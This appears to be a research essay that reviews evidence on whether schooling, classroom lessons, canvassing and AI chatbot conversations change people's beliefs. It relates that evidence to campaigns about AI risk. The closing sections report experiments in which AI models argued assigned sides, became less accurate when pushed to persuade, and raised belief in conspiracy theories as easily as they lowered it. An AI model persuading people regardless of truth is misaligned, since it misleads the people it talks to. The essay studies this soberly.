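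Fuller teaching probably raised acceptance of evolution, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well. The evidence also does not show that the effect lasts a lifetime, because the oldest people the reforms affected were only about 30 in the last survey.

A real effect of this size would also barely show in Gallup's trend, so the poll could stay flat even if the teaching worked. The average state's score rose by about 0.12 between 2000 and 2009, which on Arold's estimate would raise belief by 4 points among the pupils who came afterwards. Ten years of such pupils make up about a sixth of adults, so national belief would rise by less than one point.

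### More years of school and religious belief

Creationism might also weaken if education in general made people less religious, regardless of what they learned in biology. Researchers can test whether it does using laws that raise the school-leaving age, because these laws keep some pupils in school who would otherwise have left. Suppose a law raises average schooling by a tenth of a year and lowers religious affiliation by 0.4 percentage points. If the law affects religion only through schooling, an extra year of schooling lowers affiliation by 4 percentage points.

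*The effect of education on religion* (Hungerman, 2014) used Canadian compulsory schooling laws and found that each extra year of schooling raised the likelihood of having no religion by 4 percentage points. The share of Canadians with no religion rose from 4% to 16% between 1971 and 2001, and The Economist (2014) reported that, by Hungerman's estimate, longer schooling explained most of the increase. At 4 points a year, average schooling would have to rise by two years to account for 8 of those 12 points. The calculation also assumes that a year of university affects a willing student as much as a compulsory year affects a reluctant 15-year-old.

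Mocan and Pogorelova (2017) found in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs* that extra compulsory schooling in Europe made people less likely to describe themselves as religious, attend services or pray. It also made them less likely to trust lucky charms or consult horoscopes. The Economist put the fall in superstitious practices at 11 percentage points for each extra year of schooling. Horoscopes differ from creationism in that few schools teach against them and few people belong to a community that depends on them. More schooling still seems to have weakened belief in them.

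Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote, however, reported in 2008 that better-educated Americans attend religious services more often, even though the denominations with the most educated members have lower attendance. They suggested that education increases attendance by making people more sociable, but also weakens some religious beliefs. Their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't refute the studies of schooling laws, but it is a reason not to assume that the Canadian result holds in the United States.

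Hungerman's result is compatible with Arold's finding that evolution lessons left religiosity unchanged. A 4-point fall in religiosity would be well within Arold's range of −16 to +10, so his study could easily have missed one. The studies also differ in that Arold examined a change in what pupils learned in one subject, while the Canadian laws added whole years of school, which can change a person's job, income, friends and home town. An extra year may reduce religious affiliation even if no teacher argues against religion.

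### Lessons in religion and ideology

German states used to require religious education in school, usually for two lessons a week. In different years, they dropped the requirement and let pupils take a subject such as ethics instead. In *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, Arold, Woessmann and Zierow compared cohorts from before and after the change. They found that people who had not been required to take religious education were less religious as adults, prayed and went to church less, and were less likely to belong to a church.

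The German result fits the suggestion that creationism lasted because churches kept teaching it. German schools provided some of the religious teaching, and religiosity fell when they stopped requiring it. Beliefs that seem immune to argument may therefore depend on regular reinforcement.

Schools can also change political attitudes. China introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools province by province between 2004 and 2010. In a study published in 2017, Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students at Peking University who had entered high school shortly before or after the change. The new books moved students towards many of the views that the government had said in official documents it wanted pupils to hold. Students who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. The largest persuasion rates, which Arold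 quotes for comparison, were 50% for not investing in a bond and 47% for trusting local government.

Some students may only have learned which answers the authorities prefer, much as American pupils can learn the theory of evolution without accepting it. The evidence that the textbooks changed behaviour was also mixed. Students at one of China's most selective universities had done very well in exams on this material, so other pupils may have absorbed less of it.

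Even with these reservations, the Chinese study complicates the optimistic reading of Arold's results. The textbooks taught a government's preferred ideology and seem to have persuaded students about as effectively as American standards persuaded students of a well-supported scientific theory. Evidence that a curriculum changes minds therefore doesn't establish that people respond to good arguments, since students may just believe what their schools tell them.

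### From pupils to adult audiences

A campaign about AI risk differs from a school course in ways that mostly make persuasion harder. Pupils must attend school by law, have to learn the material for exams, and usually hear one account of a subject in class. Adults can ignore a campaign, and those who pay attention will also hear from AI companies. Pupils' views are also less settled, as Miller's long-running study found for evolution, while many adults already have fairly stable opinions about AI's effects on the country.

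Pupils under the most thorough standards probably got only a few more hours of teaching on evolution than pupils under the weakest, and an adult could spend as long watching videos about AI. If those few hours caused a large change in belief, a short campaign might have some effect too. But the pupils heard the material from a teacher, in a subject they expected to be tested on, and studies of schools cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of that setting.

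Lessons on AI would also differ from lessons on evolution in content. In a Pew survey that Arold cites, 98% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science accepted that humans have evolved, so teachers can present evolution as settled knowledge. AI researchers disagree about how likely human extinction is, so a school board could not honestly include any one estimate in the standards as fact. It could require lessons on how AI systems work and why some researchers fear them. Arold (2023), in *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?*, suggests that standards might have larger effects on topics less controversial than evolution. That could apply to AI as long as parties and churches have not taken sides.

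School lessons would also take a long time to affect elections. A 14-year-old who started a new course on AI in 2027 could not vote until 2031, when voters of that age would be a small part of the electorate. Campaigners who expect transformative AI within a few years have to persuade people who have already left school.

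## Classroom trials of teaching evolution

The school reforms suggest that fuller teaching of evolution raises acceptance of it, but a change in state standards can alter textbooks, exams and teachers' confidence together. In a classroom trial, researchers can change one part of the teaching and leave the rest alone. So far, lessons that improved students' knowledge of evolution have added little to their acceptance of it. Lessons that tell religious students they can accept evolution and keep their faith seem to raise acceptance more, though few studies of these lessons had a proper comparison group.

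### Reasoning and knowledge

One early idea was that students hold on to creationism because they reason poorly. Lawson and Weser (1990), in *The rejection of nonscientific beliefs about life*, tested 954 students before and after a university biology course for non-majors. They asked about creationism and similar beliefs, such as orthogenesis, the idea that evolution heads in a fixed direction. They also tested how well students could work out what a hypothesis predicts and check it against evidence. Weaker reasoners were more likely to hold nonscientific beliefs at the start and less likely to have dropped them by the end.

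Good reasoners may differ from poor ones in other ways, such as family background and earlier schooling, so this doesn't prove that reasoning made the difference. A smaller study, *Learning about evolution and rejecting a belief in special creation* (Lawson and Worsnop, 1992), followed three high-school biology classes through a unit on evolution. The better reasoners learned more, but they were no more likely to change their beliefs, however well they reasoned. The more religious students were less likely to move towards accepting evolution. That fits Kahan's finding that religious Americans who score well on scientific reasoning are no more likely than others to accept evolution.

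*No missing link* (2018), by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, is still the best evidence that knowledge matters. In their survey of 1,100 Americans, people who knew more about evolution were more likely to accept it, whatever their religion or politics. But they surveyed people only once and didn't teach them anything. Knowing more may have led people to accept evolution, or people who already accepted it may have taken more interest in it and learned more.

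Knowledge tests can also measure acceptance by mistake, as Kahan showed for the polling question on human origins. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* recommends a similar remedy, adding "According to science" to the questions. Without that phrase, the tests underestimate what religious students know and overstate the link between knowledge and acceptance.

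### Genetics before evolution

In *Teaching genetics prior to teaching evolution improves evolution understanding but not acceptance*, Mead, Hejmadi and Hurst (2017) asked UK schools to teach 14- to 16-year-olds genetics either before or after evolution, a change that costs schools nothing. Teachers could otherwise teach as they liked. The researchers assigned the order at random, except at schools that were unable to switch. They surveyed 1,712 pupils before the lessons and 1,519 afterwards.

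Pupils who studied genetics first improved their scores on evolution by 7% more than those who studied evolution first. In lower-ability classes, only pupils who studied genetics first improved at all. The order made no detectable difference to acceptance of evolution. Class averages for understanding rose by 0.61 marks with genetics first and 0.31 with evolution first. Class averages for acceptance rose by 2.1 and 2.7 marks respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

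Understanding evolution may still affect acceptance of it. The two were only weakly related, with differences in understanding accounting for about 3% of the differences in acceptance after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of genetics. Even if all of that reflected cause and effect, a gain in understanding of a fraction of a mark would have raised acceptance by too little for a trial of this size to detect.

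Over the course of the lessons, the share of pupils who accepted evolution rose from 78% to 85%, while the undecided share fell from 21% to 14%. If the lessons caused the whole rise, they persuaded 7 of every 22 pupils who had not already accepted evolution, a persuasion rate of 32%. But every pupil had to study both topics for exams, so the researchers had no untaught group for comparison, and some pupils might have accepted evolution anyway. Only 1% rejected evolution at the start, so the lessons were persuading undecided pupils, not committed creationists. In the classes that were tested again, generally three to six months later, acceptance had not fallen.

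In focus groups, many pupils said they accepted evolution because parents, teachers or television presenters had told them it was true. One asked, "if David Attenborough believes in it then why shouldn’t everyone else?" A religious pupil had wanted to argue in the first lesson, until the teacher mentioned that the Pope agreed with some of the theory. The pupil then accepted evolution, though not strongly.

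### Presenting evolution as compatible with faith

The biology education researchers Elizabeth Barnes and Sara Brownell want teachers to do deliberately what that teacher did in passing. In their approach, a teacher explains that evolution does not rule out God, gives examples of religious scientists and leaders who accept evolution, and lets students make up their own minds.

In an early study, *Impact of a Short Evolution Module on Students' Perceived Conflict*, Barnes, Elser and Brownell (2017) found that a two-week module of this kind halved the number of students who saw a conflict between religion and evolution. Truong, Barnes and Brownell (2018) tried a much shorter version in *Can Six Minutes of Culturally Competent Evolution Education Reduce Students' Level*. Students said it helped that the instructor respected different views and didn't force them to accept evolution, but some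 also credited learning more about evolution. These results are about perceived conflict, which students can stop seeing without coming to accept evolution.

Barnes acknowledges in *The impact of religious cultural competence on student acceptance and comfort* that the wider literature is weak. She counted at least 61 studies that recommend teaching evolution with religious cultural competence. Only a third used data to support the recommendation, and almost none measured students before and after the teaching and compared them with a group that had not received it.

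Results also vary between colleges. Ferguson and Jensen (2021), in *Role models, compatibility, and knowledge lead to increased evolution acceptance*, tested a similar module at several colleges and measured students' acceptance of small evolutionary changes, the origin of new species and human evolution. Acceptance rose significantly on two of the three measures at four colleges, but did not rise significantly on any measure at two others. Students did not become less religious.

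*Conflict reducing practices in evolution education* (Aini, Supriya and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study, covering 6,719 students in 55 introductory biology courses across 14 states. Instructors taught as they chose. The researchers measured students' acceptance of evolution before and after the evolution lessons, and asked them afterwards whether the instructor had given examples of religious people who accept evolution and had let students decide for themselves. Highly religious Christians who noticed more such examples ended up accepting human evolution slightly more than similar students who noticed fewer. Students who felt freer to decide also ended up more accepting, whatever their religion.

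Both associations were small. Each one-unit increase in a student's agreement that the instructor had used the examples went with a 0.04-point increase in acceptance, and the corresponding increase for the freedom to decide was 0.08 points. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because students described the teaching only after it had finished, and someone who had just come to accept evolution might remember the instructor as more respectful. Aini and colleagues adjusted for earlier acceptance and understanding, but that doesn't remove this problem. They still concluded that acceptance would rise faster if more instructors taught this way.

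A randomised trial by Barnes and her colleagues, *Evidence for the efficacy of conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, provides better evidence. They assigned 2,623 undergraduates in 19 biology courses to watch one of three short videos about evolution. Two of the videos included material on religion and evolution being compatible, one with a Christian instructor and the other with a non-religious instructor. Students who saw either of these perceived less conflict between religion and evolution, and accepted human evolution more, than students who saw the video without that material. The two instructors raised acceptance by about the same amount.

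### How reassurance could change minds

Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,898 students in eight states for *Accepting Evolution Means You Can't Believe in God*. More than half saw evolution as atheistic, even when they could choose an answer that left the question of God open. Among the most religious students, those who held this view were less accepting of evolution.

Barnes and Brownell argue that religious students see their identity as a barrier to accepting evolution, and that the teaching removes this barrier. The fossil and DNA evidence is the same, but students no longer risk their faith or their place in their church by finding it convincing. Identity-protective cognition would predict this effect, which resembles Kahan's geoengineering experiment.

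Reassuring students that evolution is compatible with belief in God could work even on a perfectly unbiased student, so its success doesn't prove that identity was distorting anyone's judgement. Suppose a student is 95% sure that God exists and believes that evolution, if true, would mean there is no God. She can consistently give evolution at most a 5% chance of being true, and no fossil can raise that limit unless it also weakens her faith. If her teacher persuades her that both can be true, the limit disappears and the same fossils can convince her.

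The approach also gives new evidence to Christians who distrust secular scientists, because they hear a Christian biologist's opinion. But if this were the main reason the approach worked, we might have expected the Christian instructor in the video trial to do better than the non-religious one.

In a 2018 paper, Mead, Hejmadi and Hurst argued that weak scientific aptitude explains poor responses to evolution lessons better than psychological conflict does. Aini and colleagues cite them among those who would teach for understanding and avoid the controversy. That approach may work in Britain, where hardly any of Mead's pupils rejected evolution, but fail in an American class with many evangelicals.

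A campaign about AI would have little use for this approach unless a party or church made the subject a test of loyalty.

### Does the approach avoid the real disagreement?

Critics object that the conflict between evolution and religion is real, so a teacher who plays it down wins agreement by misdescribing the theory. *Protecting evolution*, an article advising teachers on religious challenges, treats it as fact that Darwinian evolution conflicts with Genesis and excludes divine intervention. Ferguson and Jensen acknowledge that scientists such as Jerry Coyne and Richard Dawkins reject attempts to reconcile the two. On this view, a student who leaves the course believing that God steered evolution hasn't accepted what biologists mean by natural selection.

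Barnes replies that evolution is agnostic, meaning that it explains how species arose but doesn't address whether God exists. She also argues that a teacher cannot stay neutral by saying nothing. In an interview with Science Religion Dialogue, she said that students arrive already believing that evolution and religion conflict, and that many take an instructor's silence as hostility to religion.

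Barnes's reply works for belief in God, but someone who thinks God made humans within the last 10,000 years does disagree with biologists, and no reassurance can change that. Some teachers therefore address how students read scripture. PsyPost's *Reframing biblical interpretation helps religious students accept evolution* describes researchers who surveyed 408 religious adults about biblical literalism and then tried to change how students in a class read the Bible. Literalists who accept such a lesson give up part of their religion, even if they keep their faith and their church.

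Other critics say a teacher's job is to make students understand evolution, not accept it. In the National Center for Science Education's *Teaching evolution to students of faith*, Barnes replies that few teachers would be content with students who could describe photosynthesis but didn't believe it happened.

### Who took part, and for how long

Most of the American studies used college biology students, who are younger and better educated than the public and had chosen to take the course. About 44% of students in the survey by Aini and colleagues completed both questionnaires, for a little extra credit. Instructors also volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in teaching evolution well.

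Students may also give the answers they think their teacher wants. Mead's pupils answered at school, with their usual science teachers involved. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because students who have just watched a friendly, respectful instructor may be more inclined to say they agree. A later survey by someone unconnected with the course would be a better test.

### Comparison with the school reforms

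Arold's study of state standards and the classroom studies both found that students can come to accept evolution without becoming less religious. The results also suggest that acceptance does not closely follow test scores. Arold found a large rise in belief in evolution but a small rise in knowledge. In Mead's study, pupils taught in the better order learned more than those taught in the other order, with no detectable difference in acceptance.

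The effect was 33 percentage points in Arold's study and seven among Mead's British pupils. Much of that gap arises because most of them already accepted evolution. Their persuasion rate was 32%, compared with the 53% implied by Arold's main estimate. The low end of his range implies 24%, so the two results may be compatible.

Arold's study and the classroom studies conflict more over whether religious students need reassurance. The reforms expanded coverage of evolution, and belief in it rose without any known effort to reconcile it with religion. Barnes's work implies that such teaching doesn't remove the main obstacle for devout students. Both could be right, since Arold's sample included only 171 people raised as evangelicals, whereas about 1,100 of the students surveyed by Aini and colleagues were highly religious Christians. But Arold measured belief years after people had left school,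 while the longest follow-up in the classroom studies was about six months. A student who accepts evolution at the end of a reassuring course may change their mind after a few years back in a congregation that rejects it.

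## Randomised trials of persuasion

Researchers have tested several ways campaigners can try to persuade adults: correcting false claims, posting leaflets, knocking on doors and, more recently, having chatbots argue with people. Most of these trials were randomised. People's views usually moved towards the message, though often not far. The main exception was campaigning shortly before a partisan election, which changed almost nobody's vote.

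### Corrections and the backfire effect

The popular idea that facts can make people hold false beliefs more firmly comes largely from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In its best-known result, which Wood and Porter (2016) describe in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. If most people reacted this way, arguing with creationists would usually strengthen their belief in creationism.

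According to the blog post *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, Nyhan and Reifler did the research in 2005 and 2006, when the Iraq war was heavily in the news, with 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. The result therefore came from about 32 conservatives, or 16 in each group if half of them read the correction.

Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues on which corrections seemed most likely to backfire, but none did. An early draft covering 36 issues had reported one backfire, on Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when the researchers asked the question more simply. The researchers told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people were "extra happy to adopt a factual correction" when it contradicted the other side. They also said they were not dismissing decades of research on motivated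 reasoning.

Nyhan now largely agrees with this view. He wrote in 2021 that backfire is rare and cannot explain why false political beliefs last. In his account, corrections work at first, but their effects fade, or people go on hearing the false claim from leaders and media they trust.

Correcting a belief often leaves the related attitude unchanged. Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood showed people fact-checks of claims by Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. Even his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change. Americans also tend to overestimate the number of immigrants in the country. When Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told people the true figure, their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

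One explanation is that few people had based their attitude on that fact. Someone may dislike immigration for reasons that would apply even if there were few immigrants. Grace suggests that people would worry more about AI if they knew its makers don't understand it. This may face the same difficulty, since a person can accept the fact and still trust the product.

### Campaign contact

Election campaigns try to change how people vote as well as what they believe. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American elections, including nine they ran themselves.

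In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% range −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800. When they added their own studies and looked only at personal contact, such as canvassing, the average was 0.58 points, and the range still included zero.

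The researchers ran the new studies with Working America, which canvasses door to door. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. In the randomised experiments, canvassers talked to a comparison group about something else, so that the researchers could compare people who had all answered the door. Voters reported their preferences in online surveys that did not mention the canvass.

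These canvassers could persuade people in other settings. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio in August 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

The effects of other early campaigns also faded. Television advertising many months before an election raised support for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, but the effect disappeared within a week. Across the earlier experiments, contact more than two months before a general election had an average effect of 2.1 points when researchers measured it straight away (range −0.2 to 4.5) and −0.6 points when they measured it later.

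Campaigns on ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a policy, did better, with an average effect of 3.2 points and a range from 1.4 to 5.0. Kalla and Broockman also describe clear effects in primaries, where the average was 4.5 points, but the range of −1.4 to 10.4 includes zero, so the average alone does not establish an effect.

Their explanation is that most voters in a general election need little more than each candidate's party label to decide. By the last weeks, the media have also told voters most of what a canvasser could. Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain the null result, because an opponent doesn't know which voters were assigned to be contacted and so cannot aim a reply only at them.

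A few campaigns may have persuaded voters when they opposed a candidate with an unusually unpopular position and spent heavily on finding voters who would object to it. Kalla and Broockman warn that these successes could be flukes.

### Doorstep conversations

A year before that paper, Broockman and Kalla had reported a large and lasting effect from canvassing. They had reason to be careful, because they had helped expose irregularities in the data of a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green. In that study, published in *Science* in 2014, canvassers seemed to change minds about same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it in May 2015. PBS reports that LaCour denied the accusations but said he lacked proof because the original data no longer existed.

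Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran a real trial with the same Los Angeles gay rights group and a partner in Florida. Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners feared a backlash. The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters by post to take an apparently unrelated survey, and 1,825 did. They randomly chose whether canvassers would talk to each household about transgender people or about recycling, and 501 people came to the door.

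The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and showed a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a parallel with the lives of transgender people.

Voters who had this conversation rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer" than those who talked about recycling. The difference was still there three months later, and the conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

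The two groups gave similar answers about the anti-discrimination law after three days and three weeks. At six weeks, the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and voters who had had the conversation were 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. A hostile advertisement then lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them was still 0.40 points. At three months the gap was 0.30 points. These last two results passed only a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction, and would narrowly miss the usual standard.

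A larger set of experiments found smaller effects. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) had 230 canvassers speak to 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first experiment, some canvassers gave voters arguments about unauthorised immigrants, while others gave the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but conversations that also included stories and listening shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

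Two experiments on attitudes to transgender people found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, the second over the phone. An effect of 0.08 is about four percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, or two points on a thermometer rating if those ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 points. The Miami figure of ten points was therefore probably unusually high.

The arguments failed, which is the most discouraging result here for anyone hoping to reason with the public. Kalla and Broockman think people resist arguments because giving way would mean admitting a mistake and feeling manipulated. A story gives them less to argue with, and a nonjudgmental listener makes it less embarrassing to change their minds.

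Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separated three kinds of story that earlier canvassers had combined. The evidence favoured "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone in the group facing prejudice, so canvassers may not need the other kinds. A canvasser could tell such a story about a person who lost a job to AI, but not about human extinction, which nobody has experienced.

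### Why the canvassing results differ

Talking face to face does not fully explain the contrast between elections and Miami, because Working America's canvassers did that too. Their work in the Philadelphia primary showed that they could persuade voters. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so voters cannot decide by party label. Voters in Miami also had no party label to go by when they rated transgender people or the new law.

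The Miami conversations also had few opposing messages to counter. The researchers showed voters one hostile advertisement, whereas a voter in Ohio in 2016 had months of advertising and news still to come. The effect of the conversations might not have lasted as long during a campaign to repeal the law.

The style of the conversation also matters. The best evidence for this is the immigration experiment, in which canvassers varied the style while keeping the topic and arguments the same. But that trial measured attitudes to a group, so we can't infer from it that patient listening would change votes between a Democrat and a Republican in late October.

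AI does not yet divide the parties much, so results from ballot measures are probably a better guide to a vote on AI policy than results from general elections. A three-point effect could decide a close referendum. A campaign to elect candidates because they favour regulating AI would again have to compete with party labels.

### A philosophy class on eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) examined what students bought to eat, whereas the trials above all relied on survey answers or votes. The researchers divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film. The other group spent the same time on whether people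 should give money to charity instead of buying luxuries.

The researchers disagreed beforehand about the result. Schwitzgebel had found in earlier work that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, and expected no detectable change. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, expected students to buy less meat. Singer is the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism.

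Campus restaurants supplied receipts for 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. In a questionnaire about a week after the class, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the other group. Dividing this 14-point difference by the 71% of the other group who did not agree gives a persuasion rate of 20%.

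Only one student seems to have become a vegetarian. The rest of the fall came from many students buying a little less meat. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical was only weakly correlated (−0.13) with the share of a student's purchases that contained meat.

The experiment had several weaknesses. Timetables prevented the researchers from assigning students fully at random, and vegetarians taught all the classes on meat. The researchers also sent students $10 restaurant vouchers. Of those who used them, 10% chose a vegetarian meal, whichever topic they had studied, but students redeemed only 373 vouchers, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

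In one possible backfire, students who had read Singer's argument against luxuries were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending large amounts on them. They may have resented the argument or realised how much they would have to give up to follow it.

A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), dealt with some of these problems by using instructors with a variety of diets and showing the film in only about half of the classes. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while students outside the courses bought as much meat as before. The receipts covered only 113 of the students who took the class, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

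The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Afterwards, 51% of those who saw it agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 56% of those who didn't see it. Even students whose instructors said they ate meat themselves moved towards Rachels's conclusion. This makes it more likely that his argument contributed to the change, although classmates may have influenced each other. When instructors invited students to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, the share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another.

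Nobody knows how long these effects last. The first study followed students for several weeks, and the COVID-19 pandemic prevented a longer follow-up in the second. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a trial by Andrew Jalil and colleagues with 215 economics students, some of whom learned about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Among those students, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

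The wider literature on reducing meat consumption is less encouraging, but also disputed. One meta-analysis called the problem unsolved, but Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises it, partly for leaving out small studies and relying on guesses for many effect sizes.

Meat was also a favourable topic. The researchers chose it because students' opinions on it seemed unstable and because most philosophers who write about it favour eating less factory-farmed meat. Students could also act on the argument at their next meal, whereas someone who reads an essay on AI risk has no equally obvious way to act on it.

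### Conversations with AI systems

Since 2024, researchers have used AI systems as persuaders. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can reply to the particular reasons a person gives. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used this ability to test an assumption much like the one behind the argument from creationism. According to influential theories, conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that the evidence had not been good enough, or had not addressed what believers thought.

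One trial recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their evidence for it. The model GPT-4 Turbo then replied to people in the treatment group with facts against that evidence, while people in the control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

Confidence in the theory fell by an average of 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. This figure measures how strongly people believed the theory, not how many gave it up. Costello and colleagues report that the conversations worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs and weakened belief in other conspiracy theories. They have since released data in a correction archive, and its description still gives a fall of about 20%.

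This is good evidence that argument can change some strange beliefs. It is weaker evidence about creationism, because many people who doubt the official account of the Kennedy assassination don't belong to a congregation that expects them to doubt it. A trial on antisemitic conspiracy theories is more comparable, because those theories can have deeper ties to identity and prejudice. ADL, the American organisation against antisemitism, describes that trial and attributes the original effect mainly to the facts in the model's replies.

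In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied ordinary political opinions on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to AI models that argued for a position the researchers had chosen on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

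A conversation shifted people's views by 9.4 points on average compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Reading a 200-word message by the same model shifted views by about seven points, roughly three fewer than a conversation did.

The researchers also told the models to use different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Imitating the doorstep conversations did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than half a point.

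These results seem to contradict the immigration experiment, in which arguments alone had no effect. This may be partly because Hackenburg and colleagues measured most effects immediately, and on hundreds of issues that many people had probably thought little about. A chatbot can also produce far more facts than a volunteer, and losing an argument to a machine may be less embarrassing. But a model imitating a canvasser has no experiences of its own to exchange.

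In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's choice of candidate, which campaigns find especially hard to do. They ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which the chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

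In the United States, the model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposing voters about ten points towards the candidate it argued for. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The smaller American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation, since few voters anywhere were more loyal to a party or had heard more about the candidates. Lin and colleagues measured stated preferences, mostly just after the conversation, rather than votes on election day. Early campaign contact also looks effective when measured that way, but its effect had usually disappeared by the election. A third of the effect remained in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which is more than Kalla and Broockman's results would lead us to expect.

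The newest models are probably more persuasive than any of these. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

It is less clear how many people would choose to have such a conversation. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects may differ in real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, also doubt that people would keep up long political discussions outside a survey. However, their participants stayed for an average of seven exchanges, although they needed only two to earn the fee.

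### True evidence and dense claims

Costello and colleagues had a fact-checker examine claims that GPT-4 Turbo made to conspiracy believers. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that 99.2% of the claims were true, 0.8% were misleading and none were false. People in that trial were mostly responding to accurate information relevant to their beliefs.

The larger study is more troubling because the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended heavily on how many checkable claims it made, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. They rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive and the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

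A model designed for maximum persuasion would move people by an estimated 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, with 30% of them (six or seven) inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, with 16% (about one) inaccurate.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. A model told to make facts up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. The falsehoods probably appeared because a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of accurate ones.

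Still, people tended to move towards whichever position the model defended, and the researchers had assigned it positions on both the left and the right, so people were not reliably moving towards the truth. If a model can produce twenty plausible claims for either side, hearing twenty claims for one side is only weak evidence that it is right. Most participants apparently didn't discount the claims enough to account for this.

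Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

In early 2026, Thomas Costello and other researchers reported a direct test of whether the conspiracy result depended on truth. They had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the person was unsure about, and it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. Requiring accuracy therefore gives true claims an advantage. AI companies could require it of their own chatbots, but not of a model that a campaigner runs privately.

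### Effects by type of contact

The trials used different scales, so the effect sizes in the table are not directly comparable. For instance, a ten-point rise on a thermometer does not mean that the share of people who agree rose by ten points.

| Type of contact | Size of effect | Duration | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
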